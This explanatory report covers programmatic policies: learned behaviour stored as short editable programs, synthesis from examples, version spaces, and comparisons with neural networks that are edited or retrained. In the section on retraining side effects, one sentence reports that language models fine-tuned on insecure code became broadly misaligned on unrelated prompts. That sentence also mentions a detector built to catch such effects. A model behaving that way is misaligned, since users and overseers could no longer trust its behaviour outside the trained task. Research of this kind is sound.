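# Learned behaviour as editable programs: synthesis from examples, and inspection and correction by people who do not code

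## What does it mean to store learned behaviour as a program?

A programmatic policy is a learned rule for choosing actions, stored as a short program. Most systems that learn how to act instead store the result as the numerical weights of a neural network. The two forms can produce the same behaviour, but they differ in what a person can do with them afterwards. Someone who understands the programming language can read a ten-line program, test it, and change one line while leaving the other nine alone. Research on such policies draws on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good outcomes, and on program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs. It also has roots in end-user programming, which since the 1980s has looked for ways for people who cannot code to tell a computer what to do.

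In this literature, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose an action in each situation. Formally, it is a function π that takes a state s (the readings available at that moment) and returns an action a, or a probability for each possible action. Some definitions also use earlier information. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy over the whole history of observations and actions so far, which matters when the right action depends on something that happened earlier.

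Learning then means picking one policy from a class of candidates, Π. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two such classes. The members of Π can be all the weight settings of a neural network with a fixed layout, or all the programs in a fixed programming language.

### One heating rule, stored twice

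Take a heating controller that logs when a resident turns the heating on and off, and learns from the log. Stored as a program, the policy might look like this:

```
if someone is home and temperature < k:
    heat
otherwise:
    do not heat
```

For this resident k is 19 degrees Celsius. Now the same behaviour as weights. Let *home* be 1 when someone is in and 0 when nobody is:

```
score = 2.6 × home − 0.065 × temperature − 1.365
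heat when score > 0
```

This is about the smallest neural network possible, a single artificial neuron with two weights and a constant. When someone is home, the score is positive exactly when the temperature is below 19. The network doesn't contain the number 19, so a reader has to calculate it by setting *home* to 1, adding 2.6 to −1.365 and dividing the result by 0.065.

The same arithmetic gives a threshold of −21 for an empty house, so this neuron heats an empty house at −22 degrees, which nobody asked for. Ordinary indoor readings won't reveal this, but a broken sensor that reports −40 will. The neuron is also awkward to edit, because changing the constant to −1.3 raises the resident's threshold to 20, as intended, but also moves the empty-house threshold to −20. In the program, she can change k without affecting anything else.

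A person can still work through three numbers with pencil and paper. Adding a hidden layer of eight neurons between the inputs and the output raises the count to 33, and the networks that people actually use have thousands to trillions. Still, Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, as a working hypothesis, that specialists can now understand most individual neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. That falls short of a full account of how a network works. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the AI company Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from the long-term aim of producing such an account, towards work with a nearer use in safety. Neither line of research identifies a number that a resident could change.

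Printing the weights as code doesn't help much either. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, do this with a policy for MountainCar, a standard test problem in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley. Their Python version computes three scores, the first of them 0.969 times the position, minus 30.830 times the velocity, plus 0.575, and takes the action with the highest score. A patient reader could work out any single action by hand, but would find it much harder to tell from the code why the car rocks back and forth. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2024) even allows that neural networks can serve as approximate programmatic policies, because a large enough network can approximate practically any function. So how much is gained by storing a policy as a program depends on the language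 the program is written in.

### The language and its parts

A domain-specific language, or DSL, is a small programming language whose commands fit one kind of task. Its designer usually defines it with a grammar, a list of permitted ways to build a program. One for the heating controller could be this short:

```
policy ::= action | if test then policy else policy
test   ::= someone is home | temperature < number | test and test
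action ::= heat | do not heat
```

Each line gives the allowed replacements for the word on its left. We get the resident's rule by starting from "policy", choosing the *if* form, replacing "test" with two tests joined by "and", and filling in the actions. The ready-made pieces at the bottom, such as "someone is home" and "heat", are the primitives.

The system can learn only what the grammar can express. Suppose the resident also turns the heating off at eleven every night. No program in this language can express that, because no primitive refers to the time. The learner will either fail to fit those nights or fit them using an accidental pattern in the temperatures. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* describes DSL design as a compromise, because the language has to be rich enough to contain good policies but simple enough that people can read and check the programs and a machine can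 find them.

Karel is the most common language in this research. Richard Pattis designed it to teach beginners to program. A Karel program steers a small robot around a grid with walls and markers. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a version with five tests and five actions. The tests check whether the way is clear in front, to the left or to the right, and whether the robot's cell does or does not contain markers. The actions are move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Programs combine these tests and actions using *if*, *while* and *repeat*.

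### Synthesis, demonstrations and rollouts

Program synthesis is the search for a program that meets a specification. Krishnan and colleagues list the kinds of specification in use: formal rules, pairs of inputs and outputs, demonstrations, instructions in ordinary language, and rewards. The heating controller's specification comes from its log. Suppose the log has three entries: the resident turned the heating on when she was home and the house was at 18.6 degrees, turned it off when she was home and the house was at 19.3, and left it off when she was away and the house was at 16. The one-test program "if temperature < 19, heat" fails on the third entry. The rule with two tests fits all three entries for any k above 18.6 and up to 19.3, and nothing in the log favours one value in that range over another.

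A demonstration is a recorded performance of the task, from which the system has to generalise. Programming by demonstration is usually distinguished from programming by example, which starts from samples of the finished result, such as one correctly filled row of a table, rather than from the sequence of actions someone performed. The two overlap, because a synthesiser can split a demonstration into pairs of situation and action and treat each pair as an example, as with the log above.

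A rollout produces behaviour from a policy by running it once from a starting situation. For a programmatic policy, as *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021) defines it, this means executing the program and recording the states and actions that follow. In one rollout of the heating rule, the house starts empty at 17 degrees with the heating off. The resident comes home and the heating goes on. It goes off at 19.0 degrees, on again at 18.9, off at 19.0, and so on all evening. Reading a policy and running it reveal different problems. A reader would spot no error in this rule, but the rollout shows that it keeps switching the boiler on and off.

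In neural program induction, a network takes the examples and a new input and predicts the output directly, without producing a program. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) defines the task formally. An unknown program p has generated n input-output pairs, S = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)}, and a model M, which has no access to p, must produce M(S, xₙ₊₁) = p(xₙ₊₁) for a new input xₙ₊₁. Given the three log entries and the query "home, 18 degrees", such a model would answer "heat", but the resident would have to query it one temperature after another to find the threshold. *Neuro-Symbolic Program Synthesis* (2016) criticised the induction networks of its day because the mapping they learned was inside the network, where it was hard to interpret or verify. It proposed using neural networks to construct and output a program in a DSL instead.

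The terms "synthesis" and "induction" are used inconsistently. *Type-driven Neural Programming by Example* (2020) criticises the competing definitions, with people in each field claiming that theirs is the more general one, and the 2026 work just quoted uses "synthesis" in its title and "induction" in its problem statement. In this report, "synthesis" always means that the output is a program.

### The forms a programmatic policy can take

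The simplest form is a rule list, which the system works through from the top until a condition holds. An example is "If nobody is home, do not heat; if the temperature is below 19, heat; otherwise do not heat". In a decision tree, each answer leads to another question or to an action. When rules may join several tests with "and", anyone can rewrite a list as a tree or a tree as a list, so they differ mostly in length and in how much a person has to read. Kohler and colleagues point out that working out a single action means following only one path through the tree, however large the tree is.

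Rules can cover many more cases when they contain variables. Krishnan and colleagues write the chess fork as a single logical rule: a move from one square to another is a fork if the moved piece then attacks two different squares occupied by opposing pieces. Without variables, the same idea would need a separate rule for every combination of squares.

Neither lists nor plain trees have loops or memory. Given the same readings they always give the same answer, which is why the heating rule stutters. The standard cure is a gap between two thresholds: start heating below 18.5, stop at 19.5. But then the right action at 19 depends on whether the heating is already on, and a tree that receives only occupancy and temperature cannot tell the two cases apart. (It could if someone added the heater's current status to its inputs.)

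A finite-state machine handles this directly. It has a set of modes, an action for each mode, and conditions for switching between modes. The heating controller needs two modes, "heating" and "resting". Rajabpour and colleagues illustrate the form with a car leaving a tight parking space, an example they adapt from Inala and colleagues (2020). In one mode the car moves forward while steering left. When the gap to the car in front shrinks to 0.30 or less, the machine switches to a mode in which the car backs up to the right. The machine alternates between these modes until the car is clear of the one in front, and then the car straightens up and stops. A finite-state machine cannot count without limit, because it remembers only its current mode and has a fixed number of modes.

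Loops help when a program has to carry out several repeated actions in sequence. A program that walks a Karel robot to the wall, turns left, walks to the next wall and puts down a marker has to keep track of which of the two walks it is on, and its place in the text serves as the memory. A single walk doesn't need a loop. "While the way in front is clear, move" takes the robot down a corridor of any length, but so does the loop-free rule "if the way in front is clear, move", provided that something runs the rule again at every step. Even with loops, Karel does not go beyond finite-state machines. It has no variables, and in the grammar that Rajabpour and colleagues print, *repeat* counts no higher than 19, so one could in principle redraw any Karel program as a machine with a great many modes. Counters without an upper limit and stacks (lists that a program adds to and removes from at one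 end) do go beyond finite-state machines, and Rajabpour and colleagues propose tasks that need a stack or a queue as a fairer test of what programs offer over networks. Loops also make a program harder to read. Kohler and colleagues measure readability on policies written out in full, and a loop whose length depends on the state has no single written-out length.

The last form, a program with adjustable numbers fitted to data, can be added to any of the others. The heating rule already has one such number, k. The acceleration policy that Verma and colleagues found for a simulated racing car has several. It receives readings from 29 sensors and uses two. If the car is within 0.001 of the centre of the track, on the simulator's scale, the program aims for an engine speed of 0.44, and otherwise for 0.40. To reach that speed, it uses a PID controller, a standard engineering device that combines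 the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, here with multipliers of 3.97, 0.01 and 48.79. A reader can see which sensors matter and that the car aims for lower revs away from the centre line, but can't tell from the text why the last multiplier is 48.79 rather than 30.

Languages differ in how many of these numbers they allow. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) assumes a library of standard controllers with parameters to fill in, including the "bang-bang" controller, which is either fully on or fully off, like most thermostats. *DiPRL* (2026) uses a language with branches and no loops, in which every test is a linear function of the readings. The opaque neuron from earlier, with its 2.6 and −0.065, would be a valid test in that language. A policy can thus have the structure of a program but contain a small set of weights at every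 branch, and how much of it a person can read depends on the proportion of each.

### A short history

The idea of having a machine write programs goes back to the late 1960s. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze, 2025) traces it to Cordell Green, who treated synthesis as theorem proving. The user states in logic what the program should do, and the system proves that a suitable output always exists and extracts the program from the proof. The resulting program is correct by construction, but writing the specification can be as hard as writing the program. Programming by demonstration, which emerged in the mid-1980s, required the user only to perform the task. The macro recorder in office software is its simplest descendant. According to Lau, Bergman and colleagues, most early systems could handle only simple programs with regular structure,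 such as loops with bodies of fixed length. Their own system at IBM compared recordings of several experts to learn technical-support procedures with branches. Synthesis from examples reached a mass audience in the 2010s through spreadsheets, above all with FlashFill, a Microsoft Excel feature that completes a column from one or two examples.

Reinforcement learning researchers came to programs separately. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) starts its account in 1997, when Ron Parr and Stuart Russell had people sketch a hierarchy of finite-state machines and had the system learn the choices left open. In 2018 Verma and colleagues had the system learn the program itself, which they called programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning, and most of the policies described above descend from that work. Since then, large language models have begun to write the programs. OpenAI's Codex,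 which Arnania and colleagues treat as a landmark, turned English descriptions into working code, but with no proof that the code was correct and no small grammar to keep it short.

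## Why use a program rather than a neural network?

Verma and colleagues proposed learning programs instead of neural networks because people can read a program, software can check it, and a restricted language steers the learner towards rules that still work on new tasks. Some of these advantages hold by construction. Others are predictions that an experiment can refute, and the one about new tasks has held up less well than its supporters expected.

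### What the form itself provides

A program is text with a fixed meaning, so someone who knows the language can in principle work out what the heating rule does at −40 degrees without waiting for a sensor to break. Whether a particular person can do this with a particular program has to be tested, and Verma and colleagues conceded that experiments cannot easily demonstrate interpretability. *EliteTable* (2026), which describes a system that learns control policies by repeatedly revising Python source code, similarly cautions that having the source available does not establish that a human can interpret it.

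People can trace faults more reliably in a program than in a neural network. In a rule list or a decision tree, each action has a set of conditions, and a computer can log which rule fired when the policy went wrong. Changing that rule's action alters the policy only in states that reach the rule, and an editor can know this without running the program.

The guarantee covers only single decisions, though, not whole rollouts. A corrected action leads to new states, where old rules may do something nobody has seen. Conditions are also riskier to edit than actions, since a condition that is too broad takes cases away from the rules below it. *Kintsugi* (2026) describes a system that learns household tasks by repairing a set of readable rules. In one example, a rule to always open containers helped when the container was closed, but could waste steps on things that don't open. In another, a general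 fallback for heating, cooling and cleaning objects could break simple pick-and-place tasks that the rules had already solved. The system therefore adopts an edit only after testing it on the failing cases and on a protected set of solved ones.

How practical it is to prove properties of a policy depends on its size and language as well as on whether it is a program or a network. Verma and colleagues proved that when engine speed is nearly constant (the successive differences between the last six readings add up to less than 0.006), their program's acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. They could not prove this for their network, which had three layers of 600 units, because Reluplex, a leading verification tool of the time, had only handled networks up to 300 units wide. The obstacle was the network's size, since a network without loops is a long piece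 of arithmetic that a verifier can in principle check. No general method can check every program with unrestricted loops, but proofs become practical when the program is short and the language is limited.

A few examples can be enough to identify a program if the language allows few distinct ones. Suppose the heating controller reads whole degrees from 0 to 40 and whether someone is home, which makes 82 possible situations. If any pattern of heating is allowed, there are 2⁸² candidate policies, about 5 × 10²⁴, and even examples of 81 situations leave the last one undetermined. If the language allows only "if someone is home and temperature < k, heat", there are 42 distinct policies. When the learner can choose which temperatures to have labelled, one at a time, it needs at most six labels to find the right policy. Two examples are enough if the log happens to contain "home, 18 degrees, on"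 and "home, 19 degrees, off".

This saving comes from the restriction, so a network with a single adjustable threshold would save just as much. The saving is useful only if the behaviour the resident wants is among the 42, which depends on her habits and on how well the language was designed.

### Editing a line and retraining a network

People usually correct a network by training it further on examples of the right behaviour. This changes weights that the faulty behaviour shares with everything else the network does. The single-neuron heating controller had the same problem, because changing one constant moved both of its thresholds.

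In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*, Garg, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured how much a network's performance on old tasks can fall when it is trained on new ones. They used π0.5, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, and trained it in simulation on ten tasks such as hammering a block and opening a microwave. It succeeded 90.8% of the time. They then trained it on two new tasks, stacking a red block on a green one and a green block on a red one. It succeeded at these 93% of the time, but its success rate on the ten old tasks fell to 16.6%, and on six of them to zero. A common remedy is to mix old behaviour into the new training. When Garg and colleagues also trained the network on ten recordings of its own attempts at each old task, its success rate on the old tasks was 70.6%.

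Learning two new tasks is a bigger change than correcting one fault, so a small fix may well do less damage. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) also reports less damage. Two large pretrained robot policies learned ten tasks one after another and lost very little on the earlier ones when training replayed about a fifth of the old data. When it replayed a fiftieth, success on earlier tasks fell by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. With no replay, it fell by 70 to 75 points on one set of tasks. Someone who has kept a record of everything the robot should still do can therefore avoid most of the damage. The *Kintsugi* system also needs old cases, but only to test an edit.

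Retraining can also change behaviour that nobody would have thought to check. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reviews experiments in which Betley and colleagues trained language models on insecure code. The trained models were broadly misaligned on prompts unrelated to coding. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) presents an automatic detector for such side effects, which was up to 95% accurate in three test scenarios. A person who edits a rule can check for side effects more easily, because the rule's conditions show in which states a decision can change.

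Further training is no longer the only way to correct a neural network. In 2026 several groups changed weights directly, and one result comes close to editing a single line of a program. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, Abbas and Seraj (2026) told π0.5 to put a cube and then a banana in a bowl, and it kept dropping the cube on the way. They replayed recorded decisions with other wordings and found that the network apparently applied "in the bowl" only to the banana. It did much better when they spelled out that the cube went in the bowl too. So they calculated, without any training, the change in weights that would make the network process the original instruction as it processed the clearer one. Success rose from 27 to 106 of 128 trials, with 81 trials fixed and 2 broken. Of 15 other tasks, two improved and the rest showed no detectable harm.

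The method is limited by its need for an input that already works. Abbas and Seraj's edits failed to correct mistaken perception, a missing grasp or slipping objects. The location of the edit also mattered. When they wrote the same correction into the part of the network that produces the arm movements, the gripper closed on nothing at the start of 52% of trials.

Smaller networks allow a cleaner comparison between programs and weights. Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, gave a mid-sized language model the 1,218 weights of networks that play repeated two-player games. In 62 of 66 attempts, the model recovered the finite-state machine that the network implemented. When Crayton altered one output of such a network, the model repaired the fault in only 4 of 18 attempts, although the repair requires changing two weights. When writing a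 policy from scratch, the model found the best possible one in 20 of 20 attempts if it could express it as a finite-state machine, but in 13 of 20 if it had to write out every weight.

*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) reports similar trouble when ten language-model agents tried to repair a network that steers a tractor. Without a simulator, all ten named the same cause, a lag between the commanded and the actual wheel angle, but only two of their proposed weight changes repaired the network, and three made it worse. The repairs worked when the agents had simulated feedback. A fault in the weights can therefore be hard to fix without trial and error, even when it is easy to name.

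### Do programs carry over to new situations?

In 2018 there seemed to be strong evidence that programs cope better than neural networks with unfamiliar conditions. Verma and colleagues trained programs and networks on two racing tracks, then tested those from each track on two new ones. The programs finished on all four new tracks, and the networks crashed on all four. A plausible explanation was that the acceleration program uses only 2 of the car's 29 sensors, so changes in the other 27 can't affect it, while a network that uses all 29 may learn to rely on coincidences of the training track.

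Rajabpour and colleagues re-analysed this result in 2025, together with three later papers that had reached similar conclusions. Two of the four used car racing, one used Karel, and one used the parking task with the finite-state machine. They suspected that the networks had failed because of their setup and training, so they changed both.

For racing they changed the reward, which at each moment is

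```
β × (speed along the track)
  − (speed across the track)
  − speed × (distance from the centre line)
```

The original experiments used β = 1. When the car points straight ahead, its reward is speed × (β − distance), where distance is 0 at the centre of the track and 1 at the edge. With β = 1, going faster increases the reward anywhere on the track. With β = 0.5, going faster reduces the reward once the car is more than halfway to the edge. Networks trained with β = 0.5 learn to drive more cautiously.

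| Track | Program | Network, β = 1 | Network, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76% finished) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69% finished) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (all finished) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (all finished) |

The times are minutes and seconds per lap. The cautious networks trained on Aalborg beat the program on all three tracks in their group, including the training track. But only 13 of 30 networks learned G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 learned Aalborg, and the percentages count only those. This low success rate is a drawback, though a developer can spot the failures during training and discard those networks. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that the programs worked on other tracks because the search never found fast programs, and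 that a program tuned as hard as the original network would crash too.

In the Karel experiments, Rajabpour and colleagues changed the network's input. A network in the original comparison received the whole grid. It did well on three of five tasks on small grids but scored almost zero on all five at 100 by 100 cells. Rajabpour and colleagues used a simpler network and gave it the same local tests that a Karel program has, such as whether the way in front is clear. They also gave it its last action, because a robot on a staircase has the same surroundings whether it is going up or down. After training on grids 8 or 12 cells wide, this network got full marks at 100 by 100 on four of the five tasks, including two on which the programs in the original paper had averaged 0.21 and 0.45. On the fifth task, Harvester, its score dropped from 0.59 to 0.04.

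The parking results were less clear. The policies were trained on gaps of 12.0 to 13.5 units between the parked cars and tested on gaps of 11.0 to 12.0. Two of the 30 learned state machines solved all 100 test cases. None of the 15 networks did, although six had solved every training case. On average, the networks solved 18% of the test cases, down from 86% in training, and the machines solved 16%, down from 26%. A developer who can train many policies and keep the best would prefer the machines here, but neither method is reliable.

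In racing and Karel, then, the programs' advantage came mostly from narrow inputs and modest speed, which a network can also have. The language still helped, because anyone who designs a small language has to choose the inputs at the start. Rajabpour and colleagues chose their networks' inputs and reward after seeing where earlier networks had failed.

*Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion in classical planning, where older methods can learn policies that provably solve every problem of a given type. Neural policies fell short of this mainly because the kind of network used has known limits on what it can express. The rest of the shortfall came from a trade-off between generality and optimality, since in some domains no policy that solves every problem can also be optimal. The fast networks that crashed look like a case of the same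 trade-off.

Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to do better than networks where a task needs a data structure that networks struggle to learn, such as a stack or a queue. Their example is a maze with corridors two cells wide, where following the right-hand wall no longer works and the robot has to keep track of where it has been. A recurrent network, which has its own memory, scored 0.09 out of 1 on 20-by-20 mazes. FunSearch, a method that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the better versions, arrived at breadth-first search after 21 rounds. This textbook algorithm, which keeps a queue of places to explore, scored 1.00 at both 20 by 20 and 100 by 100. However, the comparison has a flaw that they criticise in other people's work. Their program reads the whole map, including the position of the goal, although they describe the task as one in which the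 robot senses only the cells around it. The result also comes from a single run. It makes their prediction plausible but is not a fair test of it.

### The case against programs

Programs can perform worse than neural networks. Verma and colleagues' programs took 13% longer per lap than the networks on the easier training track and 45% longer on the harder one. It is hard to say how much of this gap comes from the programming language and how much from a search that missed better programs.

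Somebody also has to design the language. The racing programs came from a hand-written template that limited the search to PID controllers and conditions for switching between them. Without the template, twelve hours of searching found no program that could finish a lap. So someone who knew control engineering had already supplied much of the solution. On the harder track, the search also failed when it had no trained network to imitate, so the developers had to train a network anyway.

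A program also gets harder to understand as it grows. To know when the 700th rule in a list applies, a reader has to know that none of the 699 above it does. A computer can still log which rule fired, and changing that rule's action is as local as it would be in a list of ten. But judging whether the change is right gets harder, because nobody can keep all the other rules in mind.

These drawbacks may leave few tasks for which learning a program is the best choice. If a task is simple enough for a short program, an engineer could perhaps write the program by hand, or a small network with the right inputs would do. For tasks that require learning, such as recognising objects, a short program may not exist. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-6 Astra to design a classifier for handwritten digits from its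 knowledge of their shapes and write it directly into a network's weights. The classifier got 50% of the digits right, against 97% for a network with the same layout that had learned from examples. On simple arcade games, where a few explicit rules are enough to play well, every model they tested did better writing a program than writing weights.

This is a good objection to programs as a way to get higher scores, but it applies less to the resident with the heating controller. She can't hire an engineer each time her habits change, and she couldn't edit a small network herself even if it performed as well as a program.

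The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known general argument for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She objected to keeping an opaque model and attaching a separate explanation to it. An explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it, and one that doesn't is wrong in some cases, which the user can't identify. Rudin also argued that readable models need not be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful, structured features. Her main example was a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences, which predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use.

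The first half of Rudin's argument applies directly to programmatic policies, because the program a person reads is the same one that runs. The second half applies less well. Her example uses court records, which come in named columns, whereas a robot's camera produces pixels. A wrong prediction about one defendant doesn't alter the next case, but a steering error changes every situation that follows. The lap times also show a loss of performance that is absent from her example.

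Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued the opposing view the same year in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing how it worked, and they were justified because they had evidence that it did. If an opaque system makes better diagnoses than a readable one, insisting on the readable one harms patients. London would instead require rigorous testing for each specific use. His argument is strong where many people face the same decision and someone can run a trial. It is much weaker when a policy has to suit one household, because nobody will run a trial there, and a failed test shows that the heating is wrong but not what to change.

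## How is a program found from a few examples or demonstrations?

One household can supply only a handful of examples, and many programs will fit them. A synthesiser therefore has to find programs that fit the examples, which is mostly a matter of searching efficiently, and then choose the one the user meant. To choose, it must either rely on assumptions about what people usually want or ask the user.

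### The formal problem

Le Goues (2020), in *Lecture Notes*, writes the general synthesis problem in one line:

```
∃P . ∀x . φ(x, P(x))
```

The synthesis problem is to find a program P whose output P(x) meets the specification φ for every input x. When the user gives only examples, φ constrains the output only for the inputs in those examples. The problem is then to find a program P in a given language L such that P(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every example (xᵢ, yᵢ).

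Usually many programs qualify, and the standard preference is for the shortest. If some examples may be wrong, a synthesiser can trade length against errors by minimising

```
cost(P) = length(P) + λ × errors(P)
```

Here length is the number of bits needed to write the program down, errors is the number of examples it gets wrong, and λ sets how many extra bits are worth accepting to get one more example right.

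This cost has a Bayesian reading. Suppose that, before seeing any examples, we give each program a probability proportional to 2^(−length), so that every extra bit halves it. Suppose also that each example is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a program after seeing n examples is then proportional to

```
2^(−length) × ε^errors × (1 − ε)^(n − errors)
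```

Taking the negative logarithm to base 2 gives the sum above, plus a constant, with λ = log₂((1 − ε)/ε). The most probable program is therefore the one with the lowest sum. If one example in ten is wrong, λ is about 3.2, so a 10-bit program that gets one example wrong has a sum of 13.2 and is preferred to a 14-bit program that gets them all right, whose sum is 14. If one in a hundred is wrong, λ is about 6.6, which raises the shorter program's sum to 16.6, and the longer program is preferred. If examples are never wrong, λ is infinite and only programs that fit every example remain.

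The starting probabilities, known as the prior, can be based on how often people write each kind of program instead of on program length. Language models now often supply these probabilities.

### Four thresholds and one question

Suppose a neighbour installs the same heating controller, with a thermometer that reads whole degrees. Her log has three entries: the heating was on when she was home and it was 17 degrees, off when she was home and it was 21, and off when she was away and it was 17.

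As with the first resident's log, no rule that tests only the temperature fits all three entries. The rule "if someone is home and temperature < k, heat" fits whenever k is above 17 and no higher than 21, which leaves 18, 19, 20 and 21. These four programs are equally long, so a preference for short programs can't separate them. The system could guess, perhaps using figures on how warm most people keep their homes. It could also ask her about another situation, and some questions are more useful than others:

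| Situation | k = 18 | k = 19 | k = 20 | k = 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| home, 18 degrees | off | heat | heat | heat |
| home, 19 degrees | off | off | heat | heat |
| home, 20 degrees | off | off | off | heat |
| away, 19 degrees | off | off | off | off |

Asking what to do at 19 degrees when someone is home splits the candidates in half. If she answers "heat", only the programs with 20 and 21 remain, and a question about 20 degrees distinguishes them. Asking about 18 degrees first might leave three candidates. Asking about the empty house would eliminate none, since all four programs give the same answer.

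If the four thresholds are equally likely, identifying the right one takes two bits of information. The question about 19 degrees supplies one bit, and the question about 18 supplies 0.81 bits on average.

However, the table lists only four of the many programs in the language that fit the log. Another one heats the house below 5 degrees whether or not anyone is home, and otherwise follows the neighbour's rule. Many people would want this program because it protects the pipes from frost. It is longer than the other four, so a preference for short programs ranks it below them. Even a good question can only separate the candidates that the system is considering, so questions about an occupied house at 19 or 20 degrees will never reveal that she wants frost protection.

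### Searching the language

The most direct search method generates programs from the grammar one at a time and tests each on the examples. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, two important design decisions are how to prune the search and what order to generate programs in, which affects the result as well as the speed. If the search goes from short programs to long ones, no program that fits the examples is shorter than the first one found.

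A bottom-up search starts with the smallest pieces of the language and combines them. With thresholds from 0 to 41, the heating language has 43 basic tests, one for whether someone is home and 42 for the temperature. There are 903 ways to join two of them with "and". But on the neighbour's three log entries, the 43 tests behave in only four ways. Temperature tests with thresholds up to 17 are false for all three entries, those from 18 to 21 are true at 17 degrees and false at 21, and those from 22 are true for all three. The "home" test is true for the first two entries and false for the third. The search can keep one test of each kind, which leaves six pairs to try, and only one of these produces heat, off, off.

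A top-down search starts with an outline of a program and fills in the gaps. It can rule out many programs at once. The log contains both "heat" and "do not heat" at 17 degrees, so no number can make "if temperature < ?, heat; otherwise do not heat" fit it, and the search can discard that outline and all 42 ways of completing it.

Some pruning of this kind is necessary, because the number of programs multiplies with every added piece. But the bottom-up shortcut also discards useful information. It keeps one of the four thresholds from 18 to 21 and drops the other three, so the system has no record of the alternatives it could ask about.

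### How FlashFill keeps every candidate

*Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) presents FlashFill, which keeps a compact description of all the programs that fit the user's examples. Gulwani had studied Excel help forums, where users mostly explained what they wanted by giving examples, and experts replied with programs. In one thread, an expert needed three attempts to extract a phone number from a column of messy text, because the user's first examples had all looked alike. Gulwani wanted software to take over the expert's role and answer in seconds instead of days.

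The set of all programs in a language that fit the examples is called a version space. Version space algebra is a way of storing such sets and combining them without listing their members. Suppose a user wants the middle part of a phone number and gives the example "425-706-7709" → "706". A program that extracts it needs a rule for where to start and a rule for where to stop. Four of the many possible rules for each are:

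| Start | Stop | 425-706-7709 | (425)-706-7709 | 510.220.5586 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| after the first hyphen | before the last hyphen | fits | fits | fails |
| where the second number begins | where the second number ends | fits | fits | fits |
| 4 characters from the left | 7 characters from the left | fits | fails | fits |
| 8 characters from the right | 5 characters from the right | fits | fits | fits |

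Any start rule can combine with any stop rule, so after one example these eight rules represent 16 programs. A second example, "(425)-706-7709" → "706", eliminates the rules that count from the left and leaves 3 × 3 = 9 programs. A third, "510.220.5586" → "220", eliminates the hyphen rules and leaves four. At each step the system only has to find the rules that two short lists have in common. With a thousand rules for each end, two thousand stored rules would represent a million programs.

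When an output has several parts, the system also has to work out where to divide it. There are 2,048 ways to cut the 12 characters of "425-706-7709" into consecutive pieces, but only 78 possible pieces. The system works out how to produce each piece once and stores the results as a network, in which every path from the first character to the last is a complete program.

Sometimes no single program fits all the examples. If the user also wants "745-8139" to become "425-745-8139", with a default area code, short numbers need a different program. The system groups examples that a single program can fit, tries to form as few groups as possible, and then looks for a test that tells the groups apart. Here the test is whether the cell contains three separate numbers.

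Gulwani ranked the remaining programs with hand-written preferences. Rules that refer to patterns rank above rules that count characters, and copying text from the input ranks above inserting fixed text. In the phone example, the system would choose "the second number". All four remaining programs give the same result for ordinary ten-digit numbers, but a program that counts from the right fails when the number has an extension at the end.

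The system can keep all the candidate programs instead of choosing one. It runs them on the rest of the column and highlights any cell where their outputs differ, so that the user can check it.

Gulwani tested a prototype on more than 100 tasks from help forums and the Excel team. If the user began with an example of each format in the column (typically one to three formats), the prototype usually needed one round of interaction. No task needed more than four rounds or ten examples. Each round took less than a tenth of a second on average. These counts leave out tasks that the language couldn't express, such as turning a date into a day of the week.

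One of Gulwani's colleagues used the tool to count visits to web pages in a "pictures" folder. He gave examples in which visits counted only if the address contained "pictures", and the results were correct. But instead of checking for that word, the program checked whether the address had at least six slashes, which happened to be true of all the picture pages in the spreadsheet and no others. It would have wrongly counted visits to a deeply nested page in another folder. Reading the program would have exposed this problem even though the output was correct.

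### Solving for the missing parts

Constraint solving turns the search into a set of equations and conditions. In the neighbour's rule, k is the unknown. To match the log, 17 < k must be true and 21 < k must be false, and a solver returns a value that satisfies both conditions, such as 18. The unknown parts, or holes, can also be whole tests and actions from the grammar, so the same method can find a rule's structure as well as its numbers.

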